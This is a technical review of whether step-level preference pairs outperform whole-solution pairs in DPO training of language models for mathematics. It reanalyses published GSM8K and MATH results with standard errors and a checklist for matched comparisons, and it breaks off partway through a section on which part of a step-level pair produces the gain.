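# Whether step-level preference pairs beat outcome-level pairs in training language models for mathematics

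## The kinds of preference pair and how to compare them fairly

Preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of outputs for the same input, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The training raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. In work on chatbots, people usually supply the labels. In mathematics, a program can supply them by comparing the model's final answer with an answer key, since most practice problems have one final answer. The model attempts the same problem several times, and any attempt that ends in the right answer can be paired with any that does not.

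However, a wrong solution often starts with several correct steps. Since 2024, some research groups have built pairs that contrast two versions of a single step instead of two whole solutions, and they report higher accuracy. These experiments can easily change other things along with the kind of pair. Judging them requires knowing what each kind of pair does to the model and how much accuracy can vary by chance.

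### The DPO loss

The usual training method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Earlier methods fitted a separate reward model to human comparisons and then ran reinforcement learning against it. DPO needs neither, and minimizes one loss over a fixed set of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

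Here $x$ is the input, $y_w$ the chosen output (the "winner") and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $D$, the set of pairs. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, generates $y$ after $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the base model, which is the model just before preference training. It has usually already had supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. The log ratio $h_\theta(y)$ then measures how much likelier an output has become since preference training began. The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two log ratios into a number between 0 and 1, and the constant $\beta$ controls how close the model stays to the reference.

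The gradient of the loss has two parts: one raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and the other lowers that of $y_l$. Both have more weight when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-probabilities, so it can fall even when the chosen output loses probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) show this in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, and they observed it when they trained models with DPO on summaries.

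A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a number or a piece of one. The log-probability of an output is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

The kinds of pair differ in which tokens enter these sums.

### One wrong solution and three ways to use it

Take this problem: a shop has 4 boxes of 12 pens. It sells 18 pens on Monday and a third of the remaining pens on Tuesday. On Wednesday it sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much money does it take on Wednesday? The answer is 40 dollars. Suppose that a model writes:

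1. Four boxes of 12 pens make 48 pens.
2. After Monday, 48 − 18 = 30 pens remain.
3. A third of 48 is 16, so the shop sells 16 pens on Tuesday.
4. That leaves 30 − 16 = 14 pens.
5. At 2 dollars each, 14 pens bring in 28 dollars.

Step 3 takes a third of the wrong number. Steps 4 and 5 do correct arithmetic on what step 3 hands them.

An outcome-level pair (some papers say solution-level or instance-level) takes the problem as its input and rejects the whole five-step solution because its answer is 28, not 40. The chosen solution is a separate attempt that reached 40, for instance: "The shop starts with 4 × 12 = 48 pens. On Monday evening it has 30. Tuesday's sales leave two thirds of those, which is 20. At 2 dollars each they bring in 40 dollars." Nobody has checked the individual steps of either solution. DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen solution and pushes down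 the probability of every token in the rejected one, including its first two steps, which are correct.

A step-level pair moves steps 1 and 2 into the input. The chosen output is "A third of 30 is 10, so the shop sells 10 pens on Tuesday", and the rejected output is the faulty step 3. The best-known version of this design is *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024). It uses the DPO loss, but the input is $x$ plus the correct steps $s_1,\dots,s_{k-1}$, and the outputs are single steps instead of whole solutions. To build the pairs, Lai, Tian and colleagues ran the model on problems with known answers and kept the solutions that got the answer wrong. A person or OpenAI's GPT-4 then looked for the first wrong step. The model generated new continuations from just before that step, and the first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the chosen output. Both outputs can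 also continue to their final answers, which keeps the contrast at step 3 but brings the later steps back into the loss.

Token-level preference training goes finer still. In *Critical Tokens Matter*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024) keep the whole right and wrong solutions but give each token of the rejected one a score. They train one copy of the model on right solutions and another on wrong ones, and compare the probabilities $P^p$ and $P^n$ that the two copies assign to each token:

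$$\log s_t=(1+\beta)\log P^p(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\beta\log P^n(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})-\log Z$$

The $\beta$ here is a separate scaling constant, and $Z$ normalizes the scores. Tokens that are typical of wrong solutions but not of right ones get low scores, and training penalizes them most. In the pen problem, the low-scoring token would probably be the "48" in step 3, where the solution needed "30".

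| Kind of pair | Raises directly | Lowers directly | Leaves alone or nearly so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-level | every token of the right solution | every token of all five steps | nothing |
| Step-level | the correct step 3, from "30" onward | the faulty step 3, from "48" onward | steps 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Token-level | every token of the right solution | mainly "48" in step 3 | most other tokens of the wrong solution |

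All these pushes act on shared parameters, so they also shift the probabilities of text that appears in no pair.

Some methods fall between these kinds. *Full-Step-DPO* (Xu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) pairs whole solutions but multiplies the gradient of each step by a weight. The weight depends on a reward $r_i$ from a process reward model, which scores every reasoning step. In the chosen solution, the weight of step $i$ is $e^{\gamma r_i}/\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}$, so training pushes the probability of the best steps up most strongly. In the rejected solution, $-\gamma$ replaces $\gamma$, so training pushes the probability of the worst steps down most strongly. When $\gamma$ is near zero, all steps count alike and the method reduces to ordinary DPO, apart from a scaling by the number of steps. *2D-DPO* (2024) likewise multiplies the log ratios in each segment of an output by a score for that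 segment.

### Why a shared prefix cancels

The table has the step-level push beginning only at "30" and "48", although both versions of step 3 open with "A third of". Those three words drop out of the loss. Suppose that both outputs begin with the same text $p$ and continue with $a$ on the chosen side and $b$ on the rejected side. Then

$$\log\pi(p,a\mid x)-\log\pi(p,b\mid x)=\log\pi(a\mid x,p)-\log\pi(b\mid x,p)$$

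because $\log\pi(p\mid x)$ appears once with each sign. This holds for the model in training and for the reference model, so the loss does not depend on the shared prefix as an output at all. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the same result for the gradient in *TAB-PO*, a study of models that extract structured records from text: up to the first differing token, the two sides contribute identical terms with opposite signs.

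Moving steps 1 and 2 into the input therefore changes nothing by itself. If the chosen whole solution had repeated those two steps word for word, they would have cancelled in an outcome-level pair too, and that pair would have differed from the step-level pair only by including the later steps. Xu and colleagues remark that Step-DPO "resembles more of a data construction method" than a new loss, and the algebra supports this. The two kinds of pair differ most when the model sampled the whole solutions independently. One solution then opens with "Four boxes" and the other with "The shop starts", so almost nothing cancels.

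After the first difference, the gradient terms also need not cancel, even for words the two versions share. The words "so the shop sells" occur in both versions of step 3, but they follow "10" in one and "16" in the other, so the model computes their probabilities in different contexts. Yuan and colleagues analyzed a simplified case in which two outputs differ in one token and agree before and after it. They assume that the shared words after the difference are at least as probable in the chosen output. One DPO step then leaves the probabilities of the chosen tokens before the difference unchanged, raises that of the differing token and lowers those of the tokens after it. A longer shared ending reduces the chosen output's probability more. They tested this prediction on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with short answers about the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer gained probability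 only when it was a single token, and it lost more with a long shared ending than with a short one. A step-level pair therefore removes side effects on the steps before the error, but some remain within the step itself.

### The argument for step-level pairs and the argument against

Lai and colleagues argue that most wrong solutions begin correctly, and that the first mistake tends to come midway. Rejecting the whole solution also penalizes the correct steps before the mistake, which adds noise to training. They compare the step-level method to a teacher who points to the mistake instead of dismissing the entire answer.

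The argument holds for any single pair of independently sampled solutions, but it weakens over many pairs because correct steps also appear in the chosen solutions. Suppose the model writes a correct step 2 in 95% of its right solutions and 80% of its wrong ones. At the start of training, when all pairs have equal weight, more pairs raise the probability of that step than lower it. More generally, training raises an opening step's probability on balance whenever the attempts that contain it succeed more often than the model's average attempt. Outcome-level training thus separates good steps from bad ones statistically, without step labels. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this credit assignment as implicit. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives it a theoretical basis by rederiving the DPO loss with every token as a separate decision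 and showing that training on whole outputs implicitly fits a reward for each token.

If this argument is right, whole-solution pairs give a signal that is noisier but still right on average. The advantage of step-level pairs should then be largest when there are few pairs and the solutions are long. Ablations that move the contrast to other steps can test the argument more directly.

The first objection to step-level pairs is that their labels are harder to define. A final answer can be checked against the key, but someone has to decide what makes a step wrong. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) distinguish labels that record whether a step is correct in itself from labels that record how likely the model is to reach the right answer from there. People and strong models usually judge correctness, while rollouts, which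 are continuations sampled from a partial solution, estimate the chance of success. The two labels can differ because a model may recover from a mistake or fail after a sound step. Someone also has to choose where one step ends and the next begins.

Lin and colleagues measured how often such methods disagree. For each of two mathematics benchmarks, they took 100 wrong solutions to training problems and sampled 64 rollouts from every token. They defined the critical token as the first token from which no rollout reaches the right answer and after which the success rate stays below 5%. It differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error in 65% of solutions on the easier benchmark and 87% on the harder one. On the harder benchmark, it came before the marked error in 56 cases and after it in 31. Labels for steps should agree more often, since matching a step is easier than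 matching a single token, but two step-level datasets built from the same wrong solutions can still place the contrast at different points.

The chosen step can be faulty too. Lai and colleagues note that a continuation may reach the right answer through an incorrect step, and that a person or GPT-4 may have to filter out such cases. Checking steps by reading or sampling costs money, while checking final answers against a key is nearly free.

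The remaining objection is that a step-level pair contains less of the solution. In the example, the step-level pair leaves out subtracting Tuesday's sales and multiplying by the price, whereas the outcome-level pair includes a complete solution that works. Xu and colleagues criticize Step-DPO for ignoring every step but one. A step-level pair may make up for this by being more precise, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

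### GSM8K, MATH and the size of chance differences

Most of the experiments use two sets of problems, GSM8K and MATH. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published GSM8K with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 grade-school word problems, including 1,319 for testing. MATH is harder, with 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, including 5,000 for testing. They cover seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) explains that the answers have a standard form, so a program can score them by exact match. To save time, some papers test on MATH500, a selection of 500 MATH problems.

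An accuracy on such a set is an estimate. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the test problems as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar problems. Score each problem 1 if the model solves it and 0 if not. With a true accuracy of $p$, one score has variance $p(1-p)$, and the mean of $n$ independent scores has variance $p(1-p)/n$. The standard error is the square root:

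$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a score of 55% on the 5,000 MATH problems, this gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.55\times0.45/5000}$, or 0.7 percentage points. The variances of two independent results add, so the difference between two models near 55% has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7^2+0.7^2}$, about 1.0 point. At the usual 95% level, the difference must reach 1.96 standard errors, or about 2 points, before chance is an unlikely explanation.

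That calculation treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. In fact they answer the same problems, and they tend to find the same ones hard. A paired test works with the difference in score on each problem, which removes the luck of drawing an easy or a hard set:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2+\text{SE}_B^2-2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\,\text{SE}_B}$$

A positive correlation $\rho$ between the two models' scores reduces the standard error of the difference between them. At $\rho = 0.5$, the standard error on MATH falls from 1.0 to 0.7 points. Counting disagreements is a simpler way to get the same kind of result. Suppose two models disagree on 1,000 of the 5,000 problems, and one wins 525 of these and the other 475. The gap is 50 problems, or 1 point, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{1000}/5000$, or 0.63 points. This gap is suggestive but falls short of the 95%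 standard.

Readers can run this test only if the researchers publish results for each problem. Otherwise, readers can use the standard error of one model's accuracy as a rough estimate of the paired standard error of the difference. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the two are about equal on many benchmarks. Two models trained from the same base may agree more often than those pairs did, which would make the paired standard error smaller.

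| Test set | Problems | Accuracy | SE of one accuracy | SE of an unpaired difference | Gap needed, unpaired | Gap needed, paired (rule of thumb) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 88% | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 55% | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 55% | 2.2 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 4.4 |

The last five columns are in percentage points, except for the accuracies, and the accuracies are typical values for illustration.

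These figures cover the choice of problems and one answer to each. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, points out that when a model samples its answers with some randomness, two evaluations of the same model can differ by more than the gap a paper reports between two models. Averaging several answers per problem reduces this part of the noise, which Wang found to be the larger part in most paired comparisons. Repeated testing doesn't show how the result would change with a different random seed in training, so researchers have to train the model again to find out.

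### A checklist for matched comparisons

A matched comparison changes the kind of pair and holds the rest fixed. Eight things need checking:

- Base model. Both arms (the outcome-level run and the step-level run) start from the same checkpoint, which also serves as the reference model.
- Problems. Both arms draw on the same problems after filtering. A step-level pipeline drops a problem if nobody can locate the error or if no continuation succeeds, and this changes the mix of difficulty.
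- Number of pairs. Equal numbers still leave the step-level arm with fewer tokens to train on, so a careful paper gives both counts.
- Sampling compute. The generations spent on building the pairs count, including rollouts. An outcome-level arm with the same budget could have sampled more solutions.
- Label source. If GPT-4 labels the steps and an answer key labels the solutions, the step-level arm also benefits from a stronger model's judgement.
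- Tuning of both arms. Each arm needs its own search over $\beta$, the learning rate and the length of training. Lai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.4 or 0.5 for step-level training. Log ratios add up over tokens, so the same average shift per token gives a margin ten times as large on a 200-token solution as on a 20-token step, and a value that suits steps may suit solutions badly.
- Checkpoint selection. The researchers pick the final checkpoint by the same rule in both arms, and on problems outside the test set. Taking the best of many test scores inflates whichever arm got more tries.
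- Random seeds. Several training runs per arm show whether the gap between the arms exceeds the gap between repeats of the same arm.

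## Reading the head-to-head results on GSM8K and MATH

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that step-aware preference signals produce more faithful reasoning than training on final answers alone. But it counts iterative reasoning preference optimization as a stepwise method, while *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) classes it as solution-level. Experiments in which researchers train the same base model separately on each kind of pair are a better guide. Six papers from 2024 to 2026 contain such an experiment or something close to it.

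How much of each gap could be due to chance depends on how often exactly one of the two trained models is right. If that happens on 10% of the problems, the paired standard error of the gap is 0.45 points on MATH, 0.87 on GSM8K and 1.4 on MATH500. If it happens on 20%, these errors are about 1.4 times as large.

### Equal numbers of pairs

Lai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, on 5,000 examples of each kind and tested them on MATH. The model with 7 billion parameters (7B) scored 54.8% before preference training, 55.0% after outcome-level DPO and 55.8% after Step-DPO. The corresponding scores for the 72B model were 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%.

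At 7B, the step-level model beats the outcome-level model by 0.8 points, or 40 of the 5,000 test problems. If the models disagree on 10% of the problems, meaning that only one of them is right, the step-level model solves 270 of those 500 and the outcome-level model solves the other 230. That gap is 1.8 standard errors, and chance alone would produce one at least as large about 7% of the time. It would pass the usual 95% threshold only if the models disagreed on about 8% of the problems or fewer. At 72B, the gap is 80 problems, or 3.6 standard errors at the same 10% disagreement, and it would pass even if the models disagreed on a third of the problems. Chance in the selection of test problems could therefore explain the 7B result but is unlikely to explain the 72B result. Neither calculation accounts for variation between training runs.

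The outcome-level arm raises more doubt than the arithmetic does. Lai and colleagues describe how they built the step-level pairs and list the learning rate, $\beta$ and number of epochs (passes through the data) for Step-DPO. In the main text, they don't describe the outcome-level pairs in the same way, and they don't say whether the model wrote the chosen solutions itself or whether they tuned $\beta$ separately for the outcome-level arm.

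Another of their experiments shows that it matters who wrote the chosen text. When they replaced the model's own correct steps with corrections by GPT-4, the 7B score fell from 55.8% to 55.1%, about the same as outcome-level DPO. They attribute this to the model giving a very low probability to text it didn't write and having trouble learning to raise it. Most of their problems came with worked solutions from a different model, DeepSeekMath. If those solutions served as the chosen side of the outcome-level pairs, the 0.8-point gap between step-level and outcome-level pairs could be due as much to the change of writer as to the type of pair.

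An unsuitable $\beta$ could also put the outcome-level arm at a disadvantage. DPO weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log ratios. With $\beta = 0.4$, the value for Step-DPO at 7B, a gap of 10 reduces this weight to 2%. A pair of 200-token solutions reaches that gap when, on average, each chosen token gains 0.025 in log-probability and each rejected token loses 0.025. Step-level outputs are far shorter, so with the same $\beta$ in both arms, the outcome-level arm would almost stop learning from a pair much earlier than the step-level arm would.

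Lai and colleagues also measured how well each trained model told chosen outputs from rejected ones on 3,000 held-out examples. The outcome-level model did worse, and its reward margin stopped growing early. This is weak evidence of how well the models solve problems, because a model can rank pairs well without writing better solutions. Ranking ability may not even generalize. Chen and colleagues found that a model they trained on step-level pairs ranked its training pairs accurately but did poorly on pairs from test problems.

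Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, came closer to a matched comparison. They take a solution with the right answer, cut it after a random step and sample new endings until one reaches a wrong answer. The original ending becomes the chosen output and the new ending the rejected one. Both outputs run to the final answer, and the answer key supplies the label, so nobody has to locate an error. The method assumes every step of the original solution is correct. To check this, they read 87 solutions with right answers and found errors in 2 of the 369 steps.

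For the three 7B models, the step-level arm mixes about 12,000 ordinary outcome-level pairs with about 18,000 step-controlled pairs. A control arm replaces the step-controlled pairs with more outcome-level pairs, keeping the total at about 30,000. Both arms use the same learning rate, $\beta$ and number of epochs. The experiment therefore tests whether adding step-controlled pairs helps more than adding further outcome-level pairs. It does not test training on step-controlled pairs alone.

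The step-controlled arm scored higher than the equal-sized control on both benchmarks for every model. On MATH, its lead was 2.0, 0.3 and 2.2 points for the 7B models and 0.6 points for a 20B model. On GSM8K, the leads were 1.1, 0.3, 2.1 and 0.3 points, in the same order. If the two arms disagree on 10% of problems, the two large gaps on MATH are more than four standard errors, while the two small ones could easily be due to chance. Lu and colleagues report no error bars, citing the cost of training.

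Much of the 2.2-point gap on MathCoder-Mistral-7B comes from a weak control. Outcome-level DPO scored 42.9% on MATH with 12,000 pairs but 41.1% with the control's 31,000. Two epochs on the larger set mean about two and a half times as many updates, so the control may have trained for too long. The step-controlled arm leads the smaller outcome-level run by 0.4 points. Using each model's better outcome-level run as the baseline reduces the average lead on MATH from 1.3 points to 0.8, though picking the better of two test scores somewhat favours the baseline.

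The rejected outputs also differ in sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. For the ordinary pairs, the temperature was 1. For the step-controlled endings, it started at 1.1 and rose by 0.05 with each step, to at most 1.4, to make errors more common. Errors at high temperature may be less typical of the model than its ordinary mistakes, which could make them less useful to train against, but they could also widen the variety of mistakes in the data. The experiment cannot separate the effect of temperature from the effect of the shared beginning.

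### Step-level training with other changes

Chen and colleagues found wider gaps than these, but their step-level arm has several extra parts. They started from DeepSeekMath-Base-7B and fine-tuned it on 27,000 worked solutions that include Python code. They then built pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of partial solutions and scores each step by the results of the branches beyond it. A value head, which is a small extra output layer, learns to predict these scores. Their method, step-level value preference optimization (SVPO), minimizes a sum of five terms:

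$$-\log\sigma(\Delta r_\pi)+0.25\,\max(0,\gamma-\Delta r_\phi)+0.001\,\big(\Delta r_\pi-\text{sg}[\Delta r_\phi]\big)^2+5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+0.25\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$$

Here $\Delta r_\pi=\beta[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)]$ is the DPO margin, and $\Delta r_\phi$ is the difference between the value head's predictions for the two outputs. The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second term trains the value head to rank the chosen output higher by at least $\gamma = 0.5$. The squared term, labeled regularization in the paper, pulls the DPO margin toward the value head's margin, and "sg" means training treats the bracket as a constant. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ trains the model to imitate correct solutions, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MSE}}$ fits the value head to the search scores.

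Outcome-level DPO scored 78.9% on GSM8K and 57.1% on MATH, and full SVPO scored 81.7% and 59.5%. All these scores come from the language model alone, without using the value head at test time. When Chen and colleagues removed SVPO's regularization term, which has nothing to do with the kind of pair, its scores fell to 80.2% and 58.3%. This eliminated about half of its advantage over outcome-level DPO. The remaining advantage is 1.3 points on GSM8K (17 problems, or 1.5 standard errors) and 1.2 points on MATH (60 problems, or 2.7 standard errors).

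Even this remainder does not isolate the effect of the pairs. The reduced version still trains the value head, which shares almost all its parameters with the language model. It also keeps the imitation term, and Chen and colleagues do not state whether their outcome-level arm had one or how many pairs that arm used. Some of the "step-level" pairs also do not share the same partial solution before the contrasted step. For each chosen step, the procedure takes up to two rejected steps that follow the same partial solution, one rejected step from a different branch at the same depth, and one complete wrong solution of a different length.

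With a weight of 0.001, the regularization term shifts accuracy about as much as changing the pairs does, which is surprising. The term may really be that important, or two runs with identical settings might also differ by about a point. Chen and colleagues give one score per setting, so the spread between runs is unknown.

In *SPPD*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, trained it with outcome-level DPO and then continued from that checkpoint with step-level pairs. A process reward model from Skywork scored the steps from 0 to 1. Each step-level pair consisted of two candidates for the next step whose scores differed by more than 0.5. They also used the scores to build the outcome-level pairs, choosing the correct solution whose worst step scored highest and rejecting the wrong solution whose worst step scored lowest.

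On MATH500, accuracy was 64.4% after fine-tuning, 68.2% after outcome-level DPO and 71.0% after SPPD. On GSM8K, it was 88.1%, 89.3% and 89.8%. Besides using step-level pairs, SPPD changes the loss to require a larger DPO margin when the reward model's scores for the two steps are further apart. Without this requirement, SPPD becomes plain step-level DPO, which reached 69.6% on MATH500 and 89.4% on GSM8K. Compared with outcome-level DPO, plain step-level DPO got 7 more answers right out of 500 on MATH500 and 1 more out of 1,319 on GSM8K. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

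The experiment lacks a control run with a third stage that uses more outcome-level pairs. Without one, it shows how much a further round of training adds, but not whether that round had to use step-level pairs. The outcome-level stage produced the larger gains, 3.8 points on MATH500 and 1.2 on GSM8K, but it came first, when the model had more room to improve, so the larger gains don't show that outcome-level pairs are better.

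### Pairs that branch at a critical step

Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPO*, report the widest gap in favour of a shared beginning. GPO stands for guided pivotal optimization, and the method looks for a decisive step instead of an error. For each step of a solution, the model samples four rollouts and counts how many reach the right answer. The critical step is the one that raises this success rate most:

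$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

where $Q_i$ is the success rate after step $i$. The model then writes two continuations from that point, one with a right final answer and one with a wrong one. Formally, the pair consists of two whole solutions, but their shared prefix cancels, so training acts only on what follows the branch.

Four rollouts give a rough estimate of $Q_i$. When the true success rate is 50%, the standard error is 25 percentage points for one estimate and 35 for the difference between two. The step with the largest measured rise may therefore rank first by chance. Yu and colleagues found that more rollouts generally improved the results, with little further gain beyond 12.

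The main base model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger reasoning model R1. Ordinary DPO scored 82.4% on MATH500 and 86.05% on GSM8K, while DPO with critical-step pairs scored 86.8% and 88.48%. Critical-step pairs therefore led by 22 problems on MATH500 and 32 on GSM8K. Each gap is about three standard errors if exactly one of the two trained models is right on 10% of the problems. Both methods used the same hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), which keeps the comparison simple, but those settings may have suited one method better than the other.

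Yu and colleagues describe each score as the average of three runs with different random seeds, which is more reliable than a single run, but their MATH500 scores do not quite fit that description. One run on 500 problems can only score a multiple of 0.2 points, whereas an average of three runs will usually fall between two multiples. All ten trained models in their main comparison have MATH500 scores that are exact multiples of 0.2. Either the runs hardly differed or some of the scores are not averages, so it would be safer not to count the three seeds as evidence that training noise is small.

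The outcome-level arm was also weak on GSM8K, where DPO left the model slightly below its starting score of 86.5%. Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with KTO, a related method that learns from single solutions marked good or bad instead of pairs. Ordinary KTO reached 89.3% on GSM8K, more than DPO achieved with critical-step pairs. The advantage of critical-step data on MATH500 also depends on the training method. It was 4.4 points with DPO, 3.0 with ORPO, 2.4 with KTO and 1.8 with SimPO. ORPO and SimPO use pairs but no reference model. Preparing the data took 1.8 times as long for the critical-step arms, and the ordinary arms received no extra samples to compensate.

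### Whole solutions with graded scores

A whole-solution pair can also use more information than the answer key provides. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, prompted a model to solve each of 450 problems with eight strategies. A second language model, Qwen2.5-7B, graded every solution between 0 and 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence. The first phase of training paired the best solution to a problem with each of the other seven. The second paired solutions that follow the same strategy, mostly a weak solution and the model's own revision of it. The two phases used 5,830 pairs.

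CU-DPO, which uses whole-solution pairs, beat a Step-DPO baseline by 3.0 to 4.4 points on three sets of harder problems. The comparison used an 8B model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and 150 held-out problems from each set. CU-DPO scored 69.8% on DeepMath, 48.7% on HARDMath2 and 44.2% on ProofNet, while Step-DPO scored 66.8%, 44.3% and 40.1%.

CU-DPO also adds graded labels, a choice of strategies and rounds of revision, so this result does not show that outcome-level pairs beat step-level pairs. CU-DPO leads by about 17 of the 450 test problems in total. That is 2.6 standard errors if the models disagree on 10% of the problems, but 1.8 if they disagree on 20%, which is quite possible on hard problems. The main text also does not give the number of pairs used for the Step-DPO baseline.

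Mohsin and colleagues' results from combining the methods are more informative. Step-DPO alone improved the base model by 2.6, 2.2 and 1.6 points on the three sets. Adding it to CU-DPO raised scores by another 2.1, 2.5 and 2.1 points. If models learned the same thing from both kinds of pair, the second gain should have been much smaller than the first. Practitioners with both kinds of data may therefore not have to choose between them.

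### The results side by side

Each cell gives the score with whole-solution pairs, then the score with step-level or branching pairs, and the difference in percentage points. A dash under the number of pairs means the main text gives no count. The last column lists the main checklist items that differ between the arms or remain unclear. Random seeds are also an open item in every row except those for Yu and colleagues and Mohsin and colleagues, who report averages over three seeds.

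| Source | Base model | Pairs per arm (whole / step) | GSM8K | MATH | Unmatched or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-7B | 5K / 5K | not reported | 55.0 → 55.8 (+0.8) | problems, label source, sampling compute, tuning |
| Lai and colleagues | Qwen2-72B | 5K / 5K | not reported | 62.5 → 64.1 (+1.6) | same as above |
| Lu and colleagues | Mistral-7B, own fine-tuning | 30K / 30K, mixed | 79.0 → 80.1 (+1.1) | 45.7 → 47.7 (+2.0) | sampling temperature and compute, separate tuning |
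| Lu and colleagues | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 30K / 30K, mixed | 81.4 → 81.7 (+0.3) | 29.0 → 29.3 (+0.3) | same as above |
| Lu and colleagues | MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 31K / 31K, mixed | 78.3 → 80.4 (+2.1) | 41.1 → 43.3 (+2.2) | same as above; control got worse with more pairs |
| Lu and colleagues | InternLM2-20B | about equal, mixed | 88.2 → 88.5 (+0.3) | 57.5 → 58.1 (+0.6) | sampling temperature and compute, separate tuning |
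| Chen and colleagues, no regularization | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | – / 56K chosen solutions | 78.9 → 80.2 (+1.3) | 57.1 → 58.3 (+1.2) | extra loss terms, number of pairs, tuning |
| Chen and colleagues, full method | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | – / 56K chosen solutions | 78.9 → 81.7 (+2.8) | 57.1 → 59.5 (+2.4) | same as above, plus regularization |
| Yi and colleagues, no margin | Qwen2.5-7B | – / – | 89.3 → 89.4 (+0.1) | MATH500: 68.2 → 69.6 (+1.4) | starting checkpoint, amount of training |
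| Yi and colleagues, full method | Qwen2.5-7B | – / – | 89.3 → 89.8 (+0.5) | MATH500: 68.2 → 71.0 (+2.8) | same as above, plus changed loss |
| Yu and colleagues | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | – / – | 86.1 → 88.5 (+2.4) | MATH500: 82.4 → 86.8 (+4.4) | sampling compute, number of pairs, separate tuning |
| Mohsin and colleagues | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 5.8K / – | no such comparison | DeepMath: 69.8 → 66.8 (−3.0); HARDMath2: 48.7 → 44.3 (−4.4); ProofNet: 44.2 → 40.1 (−4.1) | graded labels, strategies, revisions, number of pairs |

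Six rows, two from Lai and colleagues and four from Lu and colleagues, report scores on the full MATH test set and use equal or nearly equal numbers of step-level and outcome-level pairs. Step-level training scores higher in all six, by 1.25 points on average. Treating the six base models as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.4 to 2.1 points for that average. Unlike the calculations for single gaps, this one uses the spread between experiments, so it includes some of the random variation between training runs. It cannot correct for a fault that all the experiments share, such as unsuitable settings for outcome-level training. If the better outcome-level run is the baseline for each of Lu and colleagues' models, the average lead falls to 0.9 points.

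The widest gaps in favour of step-level or branching pairs, 2.4 points or more on MATH or MATH500, all come from rows with extra loss terms, extra training or extra sampling. In all six papers, the proposed method scored higher, and step-level pairs lost only in the paper that proposed a whole-solution method. Researchers usually put more work into their own method than into the baseline, and that alone could account for a point on MATH.

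## Finding which part of a step-level pair produces the gain

A step-level recipe usually changes several things at once. It moves the contrast to one step, shortens the outputs, and may also take the chosen text from a different source or add terms to the loss, such as the regularization that accounts for about half of SVPO's lead. Researchers have to vary these changes one at a time to learn which one raises accuracy.

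### Four designs built from the same solutions

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-EXPLORE*, came closest to finding which part of a step-level pair produces the gain. They fine-tuned DeepSeekMath-7B on worked solutions and sampled 100 new solutions to each training problem. They then fine-tuned the original model again, this time on the sampled solutions with the right answer, and used the result as the base model. For the outcome-level pairs, they matched each right solution with the wrong solution whose wording differed most from it.

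They then converted these pairs into step-level ones. They sampled four continuations from the end of each step in a rejected solution, and treated the first step from which all four failed as the first wrong step. In the pen problem this would normally be step 3, because a model rarely gets back to 40 dollars after counting 16 pens sold instead of 10. For the chosen side, they picked a continuation that started just before the wrong step and reached the right answer. If step 1 was wrong, they kept the original correct solution.

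With this material, they could vary how much text went into each side of the pair:

| Chosen output | Rejected output | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate right solution (outcome-level) | separate wrong solution | 74.83 | 34.92 |
| one correct step | first wrong step | 75.74 | 35.76 |
| correct continuation to the answer | first wrong step and everything after it | 75.89 | 36.82 |
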